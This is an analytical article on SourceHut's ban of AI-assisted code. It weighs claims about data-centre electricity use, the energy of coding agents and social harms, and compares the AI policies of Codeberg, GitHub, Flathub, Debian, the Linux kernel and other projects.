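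The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, expects slower growth. Its April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that data centres consumed 485 TWh in 2025 and projects that they will consume 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple over the same period. Tech Jack Solutions' *IEA* gives the 2030 figure as about 465 TWh, which implies roughly 155 TWh in 2025.

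Other forecasters give somewhat different figures for current use. The research company Gartner estimated that data centres would use 565 TWh in 2026, with servers optimised for AI using 31% of it, or 175 TWh, as reported in IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026). For 2030, Gartner expected more than 1,200 TWh, a quarter more than the IEA's forecast.

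The largest estimates of data centre electricity use add up everything that companies have proposed. Uptime Institute calculated in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) that the giant data centres now planned would take a tenth of the world's electricity if companies built them all and used them fully. World consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), so a tenth is about 2,860 TWh.

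The table compares these figures with 2,000 TWh, a round number for India's current yearly use, based on BloombergNEF's comparison. India's consumption is also growing, so the percentages for later years are somewhat too high.

| Electricity use | TWh a year | Share of India's current use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 (IEA, Tech Jack Solutions) | about 155 | 8% |
| All data centres, 2025 (IEA) | 485 | 24% |
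| AI-focused data centres, 2030 forecast (Tech Jack Solutions) | about 465 | 23% |
| All data centres, 2030 forecast (IEA) | 950 | 48% |
| All data centres, 2035 forecast (BloombergNEF) | 2,354 | 118% |
| OpenAI's goal for 2033, running constantly (Fortune) | 2,190 | 110% |
| All planned giant data centres, fully used (Uptime Institute) | about 2,860 | 143% |

SourceHut's claim is therefore defensible if "planned" means everything companies have proposed. It would be wrong by a factor of more than ten as a description of what AI uses now.

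Many of the plans will probably not go ahead. The IEA says that shortages of grid connections, turbines and advanced chips make the more aggressive forecasts for the next few years less likely. When applying for a grid connection is cheap, some developers apply for data centres they may never build. After a utility in Ohio introduced a special tariff for very large customers, its pipeline of proposed demand fell from over 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF.

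The growth is real, though. The IEA uses satellite images to follow construction at 93 large data centres dedicated to AI. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese summary of the agency's November outlook, reports that data-centre capacity grew tenfold in two years. Forecasts also keep rising. BloombergNEF's July estimate for the United States in 2035 was 83% above the one it had made in December, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026).

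### Does AI take green energy or burn more gas?

DeVault argued that AI either uses a large share of new green energy, which delays the clean-up of other industries, or leads to new fossil fuel plants.

Worldwide, the first part is exaggerated. Renewable output should grow by about 1,000 TWh a year through 2030, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. If data centres' annual electricity use rises from 485 to 950 TWh in five years, the average increase is 93 TWh a year. Even if new renewables supplied all of that increase, it would use about 9% of their output, and AI would be responsible for only part of it.

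The second part is better supported. Developers in the United States who don't want to wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants. BloombergNEF estimates that the announced plants, if all were built, would emit 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 10% of the US power sector's emissions in 2025. The firm also warns that plants meant as a stopgap may keep running for many years because they are profitable.

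That figure again adds up announcements. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to emit about the same amount in 2035, around 350 million tonnes, which is twice the current amount but only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. Data centres are a small part of the reason the world is on course for at least 2.4C of warming this century, a projection that Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports from the agency's latest outlook.

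DeVault was also right that ordinary customers can end up paying. Electricity prices on PJM, the grid that runs from Virginia to Illinois, rose 76% in a year, and data centres accounted for 38% of the costs in its latest auction for generating capacity, according to IT之家. The IEA says this isn't inevitable, since a large, steady customer can lower prices on a grid with spare power.

DeVault's concern about the build-out is reasonable, although the India comparison makes the build-out sound further along than it is. But none of these forecasts gives a separate figure for programming, which shares the data centres with chatbots, video generation and other uses. It therefore helps to start with one programmer's AI use when judging a rule about code.

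### How much electricity does a programmer's coding agent use?

A coding agent does far more work per request than a chatbot because it calls the model again after each step. The IEA says agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text queries, so the best-known figure for chatbots doesn't help much in estimating an agent's energy use. That figure comes from Altman, who said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query takes about 0.34 watt-hours, which Fortune (2026) compares to running an oven for about a second.

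The software engineer Simon Couch published a more useful estimate in January 2026, in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*. Couch counted the tokens in logs from Claude Code and multiplied them by outside estimates of the energy per token, because Anthropic doesn't publish that figure. The result was 41 watt-hours for a median session and about 1,300 watt-hours for a median day of heavy use.

At 230 working days a year, this gives:

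1.3 kWh × 230 = 299 kWh a year

The IEA equates a data centre that draws 100 megawatts with 100,000 households. That is 1 kilowatt per household around the clock, or 8,760 kWh a year. The programmer's agent would add about 3.4% to that. A typical Dutch household uses much less, perhaps 2,500 kWh a year, so the agent would add about 12%.

DeVault's comparison with cars also helps show the scale. If a gas plant emitting 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh supplied all 299 kWh, the agent would cause about 120 kg of emissions a year. A car emits that much by burning roughly 50 litres of petrol, about one full tank.

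The estimate could easily be several times too low for some people. Couch's median session used about 120 times as much energy as Altman's average query, near the bottom of the IEA's range. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day (an invented number), each using 1,000 times as much energy as that query, would use 6.8 kWh a day. Over 230 days this is 1,564 kWh, or 18% of the IEA's household. People who run teams of agents all night could use more. The calculation also leaves out the energy used to train the models and make the chips.

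On the other hand, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA, so the same work may already take much less than it did in January. Programmers have mostly responded by giving agents more work.

DeVault called LLMs "extremely energy-inefficient" for writing software, which is fair compared with writing it by hand. A laptop that draws 30 watts for eight hours a day uses about 55 kWh in a working year, and a heavy user's agent uses more than five times that. Altman has argued that a fair comparison would include the energy a human needs to do the same work, but programmers still eat and heat their homes when an agent writes their code, so the agent's electricity is additional. If the agent lets them finish more projects, it would compare better per project than per year.

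One programmer's use of a coding agent causes modest emissions, though. Taking one fewer flight would usually save more than giving up the agent for a year.

### Can a small host make a difference?

DeVault anticipated this and dismissed shorter showers as the sort of advice that wealthy people promote to distract from their own impact. He argued that institutions have to change, and that individuals matter "when they have their hands on the levers of those institutions". In his view, software engineers should influence how the world uses AI because they are able to.

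This is a good general argument, because people who can change a large system often have more responsibility than people who can only change their own habits. But SourceHut's terms of service have little influence over such a system. SourceHut doesn't build data centres, buy AI services for a large workforce or decide who gets a grid connection.

The ban would save little electricity even if all of SourceHut's roughly 3,900 paying users (as of 2023) had been heavy users of coding agents and all of them stopped because of it. At 299 kWh each, they would save about 1.2 million kWh a year, which is what 133 of the IEA's households use and roughly a 400,000th of what data centres used in 2025. At the higher estimate of 1,564 kWh each, the saving would match the use of about 700 households.

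The real saving must be far smaller, because most of those customers were presumably never heavy users and many of the heavy users will not stop. If a developer moves a project to GitHub and keeps using the same coding agent, the ban has no climate benefit, because the same model still writes the code in the same data centre. SourceHut expected this, since it suggested GitHub to these projects itself.

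Customers who stay don't necessarily save much electricity either, because they may still use an LLM privately. An agent that reads an entire project to look for bugs can use as much electricity as one that writes a new feature. SourceHut would have written a different rule if its aim were to save energy, since this one forbids accepting a single autocompleted line but allows a programmer to run an agent over the whole codebase every night and type the fixes by hand.

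The ban reduces electricity use when it leads someone to write a project by hand instead of with AI. Some people will probably do this, especially those who like SourceHut and only used AI occasionally, but they would also save the least electricity.

DeVault could reply that the ban was meant to have effects beyond SourceHut's own customers. Many programmers work for companies that buy AI tools, and some work for companies that build them. If a respected host says that AI-assisted programming isn't worth the harm it does, a few of those people may argue for using less of it at work, where much more of it is used. Public opposition can also slow the construction of data centres. The IEA lists community resistance among the growing obstacles, and says that the pace of building will depend on the returns investors expect. A boycott that cut AI companies' income from programmers could therefore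 slow construction as well as save electricity directly.

This is possible, but it would take a lot of persuasion. More than 3 million heavy users would have to give up their agents, at the lower estimate, to save one terawatt-hour, about 0.2% of what data centres used in 2025. There is no sign yet that SourceHut's decision has changed anyone's plans on that scale, though such a change would be very hard to detect. By contrast, the Ohio tariff removed at least 17 GW of proposed demand, though some of that was for projects that nobody would have built. Programmers who want to work through institutions to help the climate would probably do better to take part in decisions like that one, or to press their employers and AI companies to buy clean power and publish their energy use.

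The argument from conscience holds up best. DeVault wrote that "our conscience calls us to resist", and people can reasonably refuse to take part in something they consider harmful even if their refusal changes nothing. That can justify SourceHut's staff not wanting to host AI tools. It is a weaker reason to forbid customers from using them, since SourceHut doesn't supply the electricity for a customer's coding agent and the customer may see nothing wrong with using one.

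### How many of the social harms involve programming?

The announcement gives no sources for DeVault's long list of social harms. Several items, including deportations, policing and election manipulation, have nothing to do with how people write open-source software. The rule also doesn't cover much of the software involved. For example, the new clause allows a face-recognition program that a human wrote to help the police track people, because the program is not generative AI. Four of DeVault's other complaints have better evidence, and two of those are about programming.

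The complaint about low-paid workers in poor countries is well documented for chatbots. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, written for Time magazine, Perrigo (2023) found that workers for the outsourcing firm Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. They read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and suicide so that OpenAI could train a filter for toxic text. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work.

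That work took place in 2021 and 2022 and was meant to make a chatbot safer, not to teach it to program. Companies can train models to write code partly by running the code and checking whether it passes tests, which doesn't require anyone to read traumatic material. But the same models often serve as both chatbots and coding agents, so programmers who use them also benefit from the labelling. Better pay and psychological support for the workers would address the harm more directly than banning the code.

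The link between chatbots and psychosis or suicide has even less to do with programming. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI (2025) estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The company claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

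These numbers are alarming, but they don't show how many people became ill because of a chatbot. Some would have been in crisis anyway and talked to ChatGPT because it was available. DeVault's claim that the number talked into psychosis or suicide "continues to rise" may be true, but nobody has a reliable count. The cases that have drawn attention mostly involve long, personal conversations, which are very different from asking an agent to fix a failing test. The half of SourceHut's rule that excludes chatbot software is more relevant here, although people can get the popular chatbots without SourceHut.

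The worry about jobs does apply to programmers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, workers in this age group had a 13% relative decline in employment, even after the researchers accounted for company-wide changes.

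Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so AI is unlikely to explain the entire fall in developer employment. But the age pattern fits the idea that LLMs are doing the simple tasks companies used to give to beginners. Banning AI-assisted projects from SourceHut doesn't create jobs for those beginners, because employers who replace junior staff with agents don't usually keep their code there.

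The evidence on loss of skill is the most relevant to the rule. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports a controlled experiment with 52 mostly junior programmers who knew Python but not Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to complete two short Trio tasks with an AI assistant and half without one, then quizzed everyone on the library.

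The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an LLM's work. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The experiment was small and measured what people learned in about an hour, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have, which is what DeVault's word "deskilling" suggests. The experiment tested a chat assistant, and someone who hands a whole task to an agent might learn even less.

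How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Those who had it write most of the code generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or asked follow-up questions about the code it wrote, scored 65% or more. The participants chose these approaches themselves, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. Even so, SourceHut's rule fits this result fairly well, since it lets people question an LLM but makes them write the code. Following it is a reasonable choice for a beginner who wants to learn a new library. But the rule also applies to experts, who have much less to learn from writing the kind of function they have already written a hundred times.

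## How do other hosts and projects treat AI-written code?

Codeberg, whose decision prompted SourceHut's, restricts AI-written code much less than SourceHut does. Its members approved the ban in July by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions. About half of its active members took part.

### Codeberg's threshold

Codeberg's clause against "mostly" AI-written projects names Claude and OpenAI Codex as examples of the tools involved. The reasons it gives are that the copyright status of such projects is unclear and that little prevents them from including harmful code. Codeberg's blog post focuses on other problems, such as strained servers, expensive drives and the decline of collaboration. The difference matters for a large AI-written program with thousands of users, which has the same copyright problem as an abandoned one but isn't one of the "ghost projects" that Codeberg doesn't want to pay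 for.

Codeberg hasn't defined "mostly", and counting lines, files or commits could give different answers. Ronacher wrote that he couldn't put authorship percentages on his own recent work. Borisov, in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*, notes that the clause has no exception for AI-written code that a person has since reviewed.

Codeberg's blog post gives informal guidance that is more useful than the clause. According to the post, the ban is unlikely to affect projects with an active community or a significant history from before LLMs. Maintainers who accept AI-generated patches from other people, knowingly or not, are also safe if the project doesn't otherwise use LLMs heavily. Codeberg reluctantly tolerates small AI-written experiments, as well as custom scripts that few other people would use.

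Projects that Codeberg may no longer welcome include those that agents built autonomously, those whose developers rely heavily on LLMs, and LLM-written tools that make LLMs easier to use. SourceHut would reject a tool of that last kind even if a person had written every line. Owners of the affected projects on Codeberg don't have to move right away, and its moderators don't plan to list repositories for deletion or spend much time on automatic scans.

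Some projects fit both descriptions. A popular program might have an active community and a maintainer who leaves nearly all the coding to an agent. The clause prohibits the project if the agent has written most of the code, but the guidance gives Codeberg one reason to leave it alone and another to ask the maintainer to move it. Codeberg will presumably decide such cases by how much trouble the project causes.

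To deal with unwanted contributions that exhaust maintainers, Codeberg's guidance allows it to ask people to leave if they send LLM-written work to projects that prohibit it. Maintainers can therefore ban AI from their projects and expect some help from Codeberg, even though it allows moderate AI use elsewhere.

Codeberg's vote was more democratic than SourceHut's staff decision, but people who host code on Codeberg without belonging to the association had no more say than SourceHut's customers. A staff decision also has a practical advantage, because SourceHut's staff can interpret and make exceptions to the rule they wrote, while Codeberg's moderators have to apply wording the members approved.

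Codeberg's threshold is more lenient toward people who use AI occasionally, but it is harder to apply because moderators need to know how much of a project an LLM wrote. SourceHut only needs to know whether anyone used one.

### GitHub, GitLab and Flathub

GitHub doesn't prohibit AI-written code. Its *Terms of Service*, in force since April 27, 2026, require a human to create every account but let that person set up a "machine account" for automated tasks. A coding agent could use one to publish its work, and the account's owner would be responsible for whatever the agent did.

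GitHub also warns in its terms that output from its AI features may resemble code in the training data or fall under somebody else's open-source licence. This is the problem of reproduced code that SourceHut's supporters worry about. GitHub leaves its users to work out whether they need a licence and to comply with it.

GitHub restricts the load on its systems, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. As of June 2026, its *Acceptable Use Policies* prohibited excessive automated activity and allowed the company to limit accounts that used far more bandwidth than others. After giving notice, GitHub could also delete repositories that put undue strain on its systems.

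The hosts differ just as much over training. GitHub's terms give it and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train AI models on what users post. Individual users can opt out for the text they give Copilot and the answers they get back, but the opt-out doesn't cover code in public repositories. GitHub can train on private code only if the user has supplied it to an AI feature and hasn't opted out. Codeberg's members promised in a separate July vote that the forge would never use projects' code or data to train LLMs. Programmers who leave SourceHut for GitHub to keep using an agent also agree to GitHub's training licence.

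GitLab, another large commercial forge, doesn't ban AI-written code in the December 2025 version of its *Acceptable Use Policy*, but it prohibits users from claiming that output from GitLab's own AI tools is solely human work. This rule doesn't cover code from Claude or Copilot, and users can comply by making no claim about authorship, so it isn't a general duty to disclose AI use. GitLab also prohibits using its services far more than other users of similar features do, which would cover many of the resource-heavy projects that Codeberg and SourceHut complain about.

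Flathub, the main store for Linux apps in the Flatpak format, has the rule closest to SourceHut's. It distributes finished programs and isn't a code forge, but like SourceHut, it decides which projects may use its servers. In May 2026, it banned apps containing AI-generated or AI-assisted code, documentation or other content. The ban also covers the submission itself, including build scripts and the pull request, according to GamingOnLinux (2026).

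Flathub's old rule was closer to Codeberg's threshold. According to Borisov's *Flathub Now Rejects AI-Assisted Apps and Submissions*, it restricted submissions only if AI had written most of the code without meaningful human involvement, or if the code was poor. Under the new rule, Flathub may reject a submission without further review and permanently ban people who repeatedly break the rule.

It can still make exceptions for "mature, well-maintained projects", and apps already in the store are exempt, as OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported. An established app can therefore use a coding agent that would get a new app rejected. This makes sense if the aim is to spare volunteer reviewers throwaway programs, because age and regular maintenance are fair signs that somebody cares about the app. It would make less sense for SourceHut, whose main objections apply to any use of an LLM.

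Flathub also has an easier job than a forge, because its reviewers look at an app before it enters the store and can ask about AI then. A forge publishes whatever its users upload, often many times a day, and its operators usually learn of a problem only afterwards.

### Projects that refuse AI-written code

Projects can set rules for their own code on any host, and some set rules on AI two years before the hosts did. One of the earliest was Gentoo, a Linux distribution that packages thousands of other people's programs into an operating system. On April 14, 2024, Gentoo's council banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) gives copyright, quality and ethics as the reasons, and allows the ban to be revisited if somebody presents a tool without those problems.

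Gentoo's rule applies only to its own work. Its developers may still package AI software, or programs developed with AI help. SourceHut's exception for mirrors serves a similar purpose, since both organizations depend on code from projects they don't control. But SourceHut refuses to host the development of chatbot programs, which Gentoo will distribute.

The operating system NetBSD added a narrower rule in May 2024. Its *Commit Guidelines* say LLM-generated code is "presumed to be tainted", meaning that its origin or licence may make it unsafe to include. Developers can't commit it without written approval from the core team. The rule appears among instructions for checking the licence of any code a developer didn't write, and it has nothing to do with the climate or jobs. If courts settled the copyright questions in favour of AI users, NetBSD would have little reason to keep its rule, while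 SourceHut would still have most of its reasons for the ban.

Zig, a programming language, has what it calls a "strict no LLM / no AI policy". It moved from GitHub to Codeberg in November 2025, mainly because of faults in GitHub's CI service. Zig's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) adds that the project expected fewer violations of its AI policy after the move, because it partly blamed the violations on GitHub's prominent button for filing an issue with Copilot. Codeberg had no AI-related ban until eight months later. A host can therefore help projects that dislike AI just by not promoting it, and SourceHut already wasn't promoting it before September.

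Some projects turn down AI-written patches even if the code is good. In the forum thread *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, a commenter stresses that the first reason for the game engine's new rules is to help newcomers become future maintainers, and describes Zig's reasoning as similar. Reviewing a beginner's patch often takes longer than writing the fix, but the maintainer may gain a colleague. If the beginner just passes the review comments to an LLM, the maintainer spends that time without teaching anyone. This is one of the better arguments for a project to ban AI-written code, but it doesn't apply to a host like SourceHut, whose staff don't train its customers' contributors.

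DeVault started the programming language Hare, whose policy on LLMs is stricter than SourceHut's. Hare's *LLM usage policy* opposes using LLMs to write code, documentation and bug reports. It also opposes using them to analyze security flaws, which SourceHut tolerates in private. The community can exclude people who knowingly ignore the policy.

Hare also warns that people who use AI elsewhere, or speak well of it, shouldn't expect a warm welcome. That fits poorly with SourceHut's promise to act against users who shame or harass people for having used AI. An unenthusiastic welcome isn't harassment, but it might feel much the same to a contributor.

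Hare's policy at least accounts for people who use an LLM to translate. The project promises to read imperfect English generously and invites contributors to write in their own language, leaving readers to translate. Many of those readers will presumably use machine translation, so this may not reduce AI use much, but it lets a newcomer report a serious bug without breaking the rules, and SourceHut could do the same.

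### Projects that accept it under conditions

The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code if a person takes responsibility for it. Every kernel patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The project's official guide, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents to add that line. The person who adds it must review all the generated code and make sure it complies with the kernel's licence.

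Contributors should also disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" line. The line originally had to name the model. In July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed dropping that requirement, arguing in *coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026) that it gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and gave reviewers almost no useful information. By September, the line specified in the Linux kernel guide was simply "Assisted-by: LLM".

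The kernel's policy came out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025. Sasha Levin offered to write down what they had agreed but didn't promise to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). So the kernel relies on honesty, as SourceHut does, but honest contributors have much less to lose, because labeling code as AI-assisted may bring closer review in the kernel but is evidence of a violation on SourceHut.

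Fedora, another Linux distribution, took a similar approach. *Fedora floats AI-assisted contributions policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) describes two drafts from autumn 2025. In the first, Fedora asked contributors to disclose significant AI help but didn't require them to. In the second, it said they should disclose it, and that not doing so should be "exceptional and justifiable". Both drafts barred AI from making the final decision on whether to accept a contribution. Fedora had an official policy by February 2026, when Lucas (2026), in *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions*, borrowed from it for a proposal to Debian.

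Fedora's project leader, Jef Spaleta, argued that a ban would "only serve to keep people from talking about how they use it". One reader of Brockmeier's article replied that communities also forbid plagiarism, which they can't always detect either. The reader is right that a rule can be worth having without perfect enforcement, but Spaleta's point is about losing information. A project loses little information by banning plagiarism, because plagiarists never labelled their work, whereas many AI users do label theirs.

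Fedora's drafts were more favorable to AI than the answers to its survey of about 3,000 people. Greg Sutcliffe, who analyzed the results, found that "no" was generally the most common answer to questions about using AI for particular tasks in Fedora. He warned against treating this as Fedora's opinion, because most respondents were users and the survey hadn't corrected for who chose to answer.

Debian's developers held a vote on LLM-assisted contributions that closed on August 28, the day after SourceHut's announcement. They ranked eight proposals, from a complete ban to several versions of acceptance. One losing proposal was titled "Avoid the use of LLM: climate destruction is a deal breaker". The winner was "Responsible Use of Generative AI", with nearly 450 valid votes cast overall, according to Techzine's *Debian project will not ban the use of AI*. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026)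 expects contributors to understand, review and test what they submit. It encourages them to disclose AI use but doesn't require it.

The official tally from Debian (2026) also compares the options in pairs. It shows that 273 voters preferred allowing AI under conditions that included disclosure, while 111 preferred banning it. That is 71% against a ban, almost exactly the share that supported one at Codeberg five weeks earlier. Someone could easily have voted for Codeberg's rule and against Debian's, since Debian's proposed ban covered any AI assistance and Codeberg's covers only projects that AI mostly wrote. Debian's vote suggests that a rule as broad as SourceHut's would be unlikely to win a majority in some large free software communities.

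On June 18, Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, published 14 recommendations for contributors who use LLMs. The first is to support people who refuse to use LLMs, and the Conservancy also backs projects that ban them. But it asks those projects to treat someone who sends an AI-written patch like any newcomer whose first attempt falls short, with thanks and a gentle explanation. SourceHut's promise of patience fits this advice well.

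Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* calls full disclosure "a moral imperative". It recommends that contributors record the tool, its version and how it helped in a machine-readable form, and keep their prompts. This is much more than the kernel project asks for, and two weeks later Brauner proposed removing model names. The Conservancy's approach would be more useful if a particular model turned out to reproduce licensed code, because a project could find the affected commits.

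The Conservancy shares SourceHut's dislike of proprietary models, but it regards using them as "an appropriate strategic compromise" when they greatly speed up work on free software. DeVault put the climate first, whereas the Conservancy leaves environmental questions to experts in that field while asking developers to avoid wasteful use.

### The rules side by side

| Host or project | Who decides | What it bans | Threshold | Disclosure | Enforcement |
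|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SourceHut | Staff | Original AI-assisted work; generative AI software | Any use | Doesn't make AI-assisted work acceptable | Honour system; suspension for lying |
| Codeberg | Association members | Mostly AI-written projects | "Mostly", undefined | No general duty | Case by case |
| GitHub | Company | Excessive automated activity | None for AI | No general duty | Limits, suspension or deletion |
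| GitLab | Company | Passing off its AI's output as solely human; excessive use | None for AI | No general duty | At GitLab's discretion |
| Flathub | Its maintainers | AI-assisted apps and submissions | Any use, with exceptions for mature projects | Doesn't make a new app acceptable | Rejection; permanent ban for repeat violations |
| Gentoo | Elected council | AI-assisted contributions | Any use | Not applicable | None specified |
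| NetBSD | Core team grants approval | LLM-generated code without approval | Any generated code | Needed to request approval | None specified |
| Zig | The project | LLM use in contributions | Any use | Not applicable | None specified |
| Hare | The project | LLM help with code, reports or security analysis | Any use | Not applicable | Exclusion for knowing violations |
| Linux kernel | Maintainers | Sign-off by an AI agent | None | Expected, by a label | Human accountability |
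| Fedora (2025 redraft) | Council | Final decisions by AI | None | Expected, with rare exceptions | Human accountability |
| Debian | Developers' vote | Nothing specific to AI | None | Encouraged | Human accountability |

Suppose a programmer started a library in 2019 and wrote all of it by hand, but now lets a coding agent write the tests. SourceHut counts tests as source code, so the programmer has to stop using the agent this way or move the library elsewhere. The existing tests can stay. The programmer could still ask the agent which cases the tests miss and then write the missing tests by hand.

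Codeberg would probably allow the library, because it has a long history from before LLMs and a person wrote the part that other programs use. But if the library has 10,000 lines and the agent has added 15,000 lines of tests, AI has written 60% of the code. By that strict count, the clause would seem to prohibit the project, though the guidance suggests that moderators wouldn't act unless the tests used an unreasonable amount of CI time.

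GitHub allows all of this, and the agent could publish the tests from its own machine account. GitLab allows it too, provided the programmer doesn't claim sole authorship of tests that GitLab's AI wrote. Gentoo could still package the library, since its own ban doesn't cover the projects it packages. Gentoo would refuse an agent-written test sent to Gentoo itself, while the Linux kernel would consider one with a label and a human signature.

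## Should a code host decide how software is written?

Gentoo and Zig developers who refuse AI-written code are deciding how to do their own work, whereas SourceHut has made a decision about its customers' work. Those customers may well ask why a host should decide this for them. Most of the published criticism of hosts that set such rules is about Codeberg, which acted first, and not all of it applies to SourceHut.

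### Neutrality and predictability

The day after Codeberg announced its rule, Ronacher (2026) wrote in *Codeberg Divides* that he needed his infrastructure to be "predictable and reasonably neutral" toward the open-source software on it, but didn't need it to be democratic. He accepted that Codeberg was entitled to its decision. He objected that a majority can vote to exclude people who already depend on the platform, and that a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse in this respect than a corporation.

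SourceHut openly takes a side on AI. GitHub isn't entirely neutral either, since it promotes Copilot and trains models on public code. But GitHub lets programmers choose whether to use AI in their projects, and SourceHut doesn't. By Ronacher's standard, that makes GitHub the more neutral host, even though it has a much larger financial interest in AI.

It is less clear whether SourceHut is predictable. Ronacher found Codeberg's rule vague and thought "a harsher line" would probably be better. SourceHut drew one by allowing no AI-written code at all, so someone who relies on coding agents can tell immediately that they should host their work elsewhere.

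But SourceHut tolerates private use of LLMs, so its customers have to work out what kind of help they had instead of how much. Staff can also grant exceptions, and nobody outside the company knows on what grounds. For people who use AI only occasionally, SourceHut's rule may be no more predictable than Codeberg's.

Customers who followed DeVault may have suspected that something was coming. In March 2026, he announced a fork of the text editor Vim, a separate version developed from a copy of its code. According to Slashdot's *Vim Classic 8.3 Launched as an AI-Free Vim Fork*, he objected to LLM-assisted work on the original and no longer wanted to use software made that way. By late May, he and Hoffmann were already advertising SourceHut's lack of AI features. But leaving AI out of SourceHut's own product is very different from telling customers to leave it out of theirs, and customers seem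 to have had no clear warning of such a rule until the mailing list discussion, about a week before the announcement.

They may also wonder what SourceHut will ban next. The blogger マリウス (Marius), in *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, argued that each ban becomes the precedent for another. Marius writes all code by hand and had no projects that Codeberg's new rules would exclude, but decided to leave anyway.

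SourceHut's history gives this argument some support, because it banned cryptocurrency projects in 2022 and AI-assisted ones in 2026. But two such bans in eight years is not a rapid slide, and DeVault's reasons for the second would probably have led to the same rule without the first. He gave a rough idea of the limits when explaining why SourceHut has no policy on Palestine, saying that the staff act where they have relevant expertise and can do some good. Within those limits, SourceHut could still refuse software that tracks people online, or programs that only work with a proprietary service. There is no sign that it plans to do either, but customers would be safer if it published its criteria for future bans.

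マリウス suggested a more neutral arrangement for Codeberg, in which project owners would tick a box to declare AI-written code. Codeberg would add a disclaimer to those projects, move them to separate servers with quotas, and perhaps charge for what they used. Anyone who lied would permanently lose their account.

At SourceHut, labels like these might help people avoid AI-written code better than a ban that nobody checks, if the fees and quotas were mild enough not to encourage lying. But the company would have to keep hosting work it considers harmful.

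### Hosts with a mission

Maganti (2026) says in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* that Codeberg has always been a mission-driven organization, not neutral infrastructure. Maganti thinks the ban disappointed many people because they had wanted Codeberg to be a better GitHub, open to everyone. The post is mainly about Codeberg and mentions SourceHut only briefly, as another "openly values-driven" host.

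This is a good reply to customers who feel that SourceHut misled them about what kind of company it is, but it doesn't show that every rule based on the company's values is good.

SourceHut argues that it has politics "like all others" and is open about them. This is true in the sense that a host that accepts everything has also made a choice, and GitHub's training licence affects programmers whether or not anyone calls it political. But that only justifies staff telling customers what they believe, not writing those beliefs into the terms of service, a difference SourceHut recognized in the case of Palestine.

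The best defence of a code host with a mission is that people can use another host. マリウス compares GitHub to public infrastructure. If GitHub banned AI-assisted code, or required it, the excluded programmers would lose access to much of the open-source world. But any project that SourceHut turns away can easily find a host with more users, so SourceHut can reasonably be selective.

This sorting of projects can happen without much drama. The forum thread *Haskell on Codeberg* describes a shared space that a user of the programming language Haskell set up on Codeberg for Haskell projects. The user warned that Codeberg's rules on LLMs and cryptocurrency made it unsuitable for some of them. Other people moved suitable projects there, including GHCup, which installs Haskell's tools.

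It works less well if most of the alternatives to GitHub adopt similar rules. Codeberg and SourceHut, two of the best known, both restricted AI-written code within two months. Ronacher wants GitHub to face real competition, preferably from associations like Codeberg. SourceHut no longer competes with GitHub for anyone who uses a coding agent, and some programmers who would rather avoid Microsoft will probably end up on GitHub.

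### What can paying customers expect?

Codeberg is free to use, but some SourceHut users pay and might think this entitles them to work as they like. Nine days after the announcement, Wernick (2026) described moving most of his public repositories to SourceHut in *Saying Goodbye to my Git Server's CGit Frontend*. He loved that he could pay a reasonable fee and have the company "act like I am the customer", and he liked that it recognized him as the owner of his code. He didn't mention the AI rule, so his move isn't evidence that he supports it.

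Customers still own their code under the rule, but it limits how they may write it, which some people will see as a strange way to treat a customer. But some other paying customers presumably chose SourceHut because it takes positions like this one, and the company can't satisfy both groups.

A code host can give both groups fair notice. マリウス learned about Codeberg's rules from a banner on the day the decision was final. SourceHut at least asked its users beforehand, though only those who read the mailing list would have known. Two weeks' notice is short, but it matters more that existing projects have no fixed deadline. SourceHut could be more generous with refunds. If someone had paid for a year at €4 a month and left halfway through because of the rule, refunding the unused months would cost the company €24.

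Hårek left SourceHut to avoid having to judge each upload against the rule, but also called the rule an "excuse to leave and try something new", so it may not have been the only reason. Hårek's departure fits Ronacher's prediction that "the center will leave" Codeberg, if "the center" means people who use AI for some of their work and see no need to stop.

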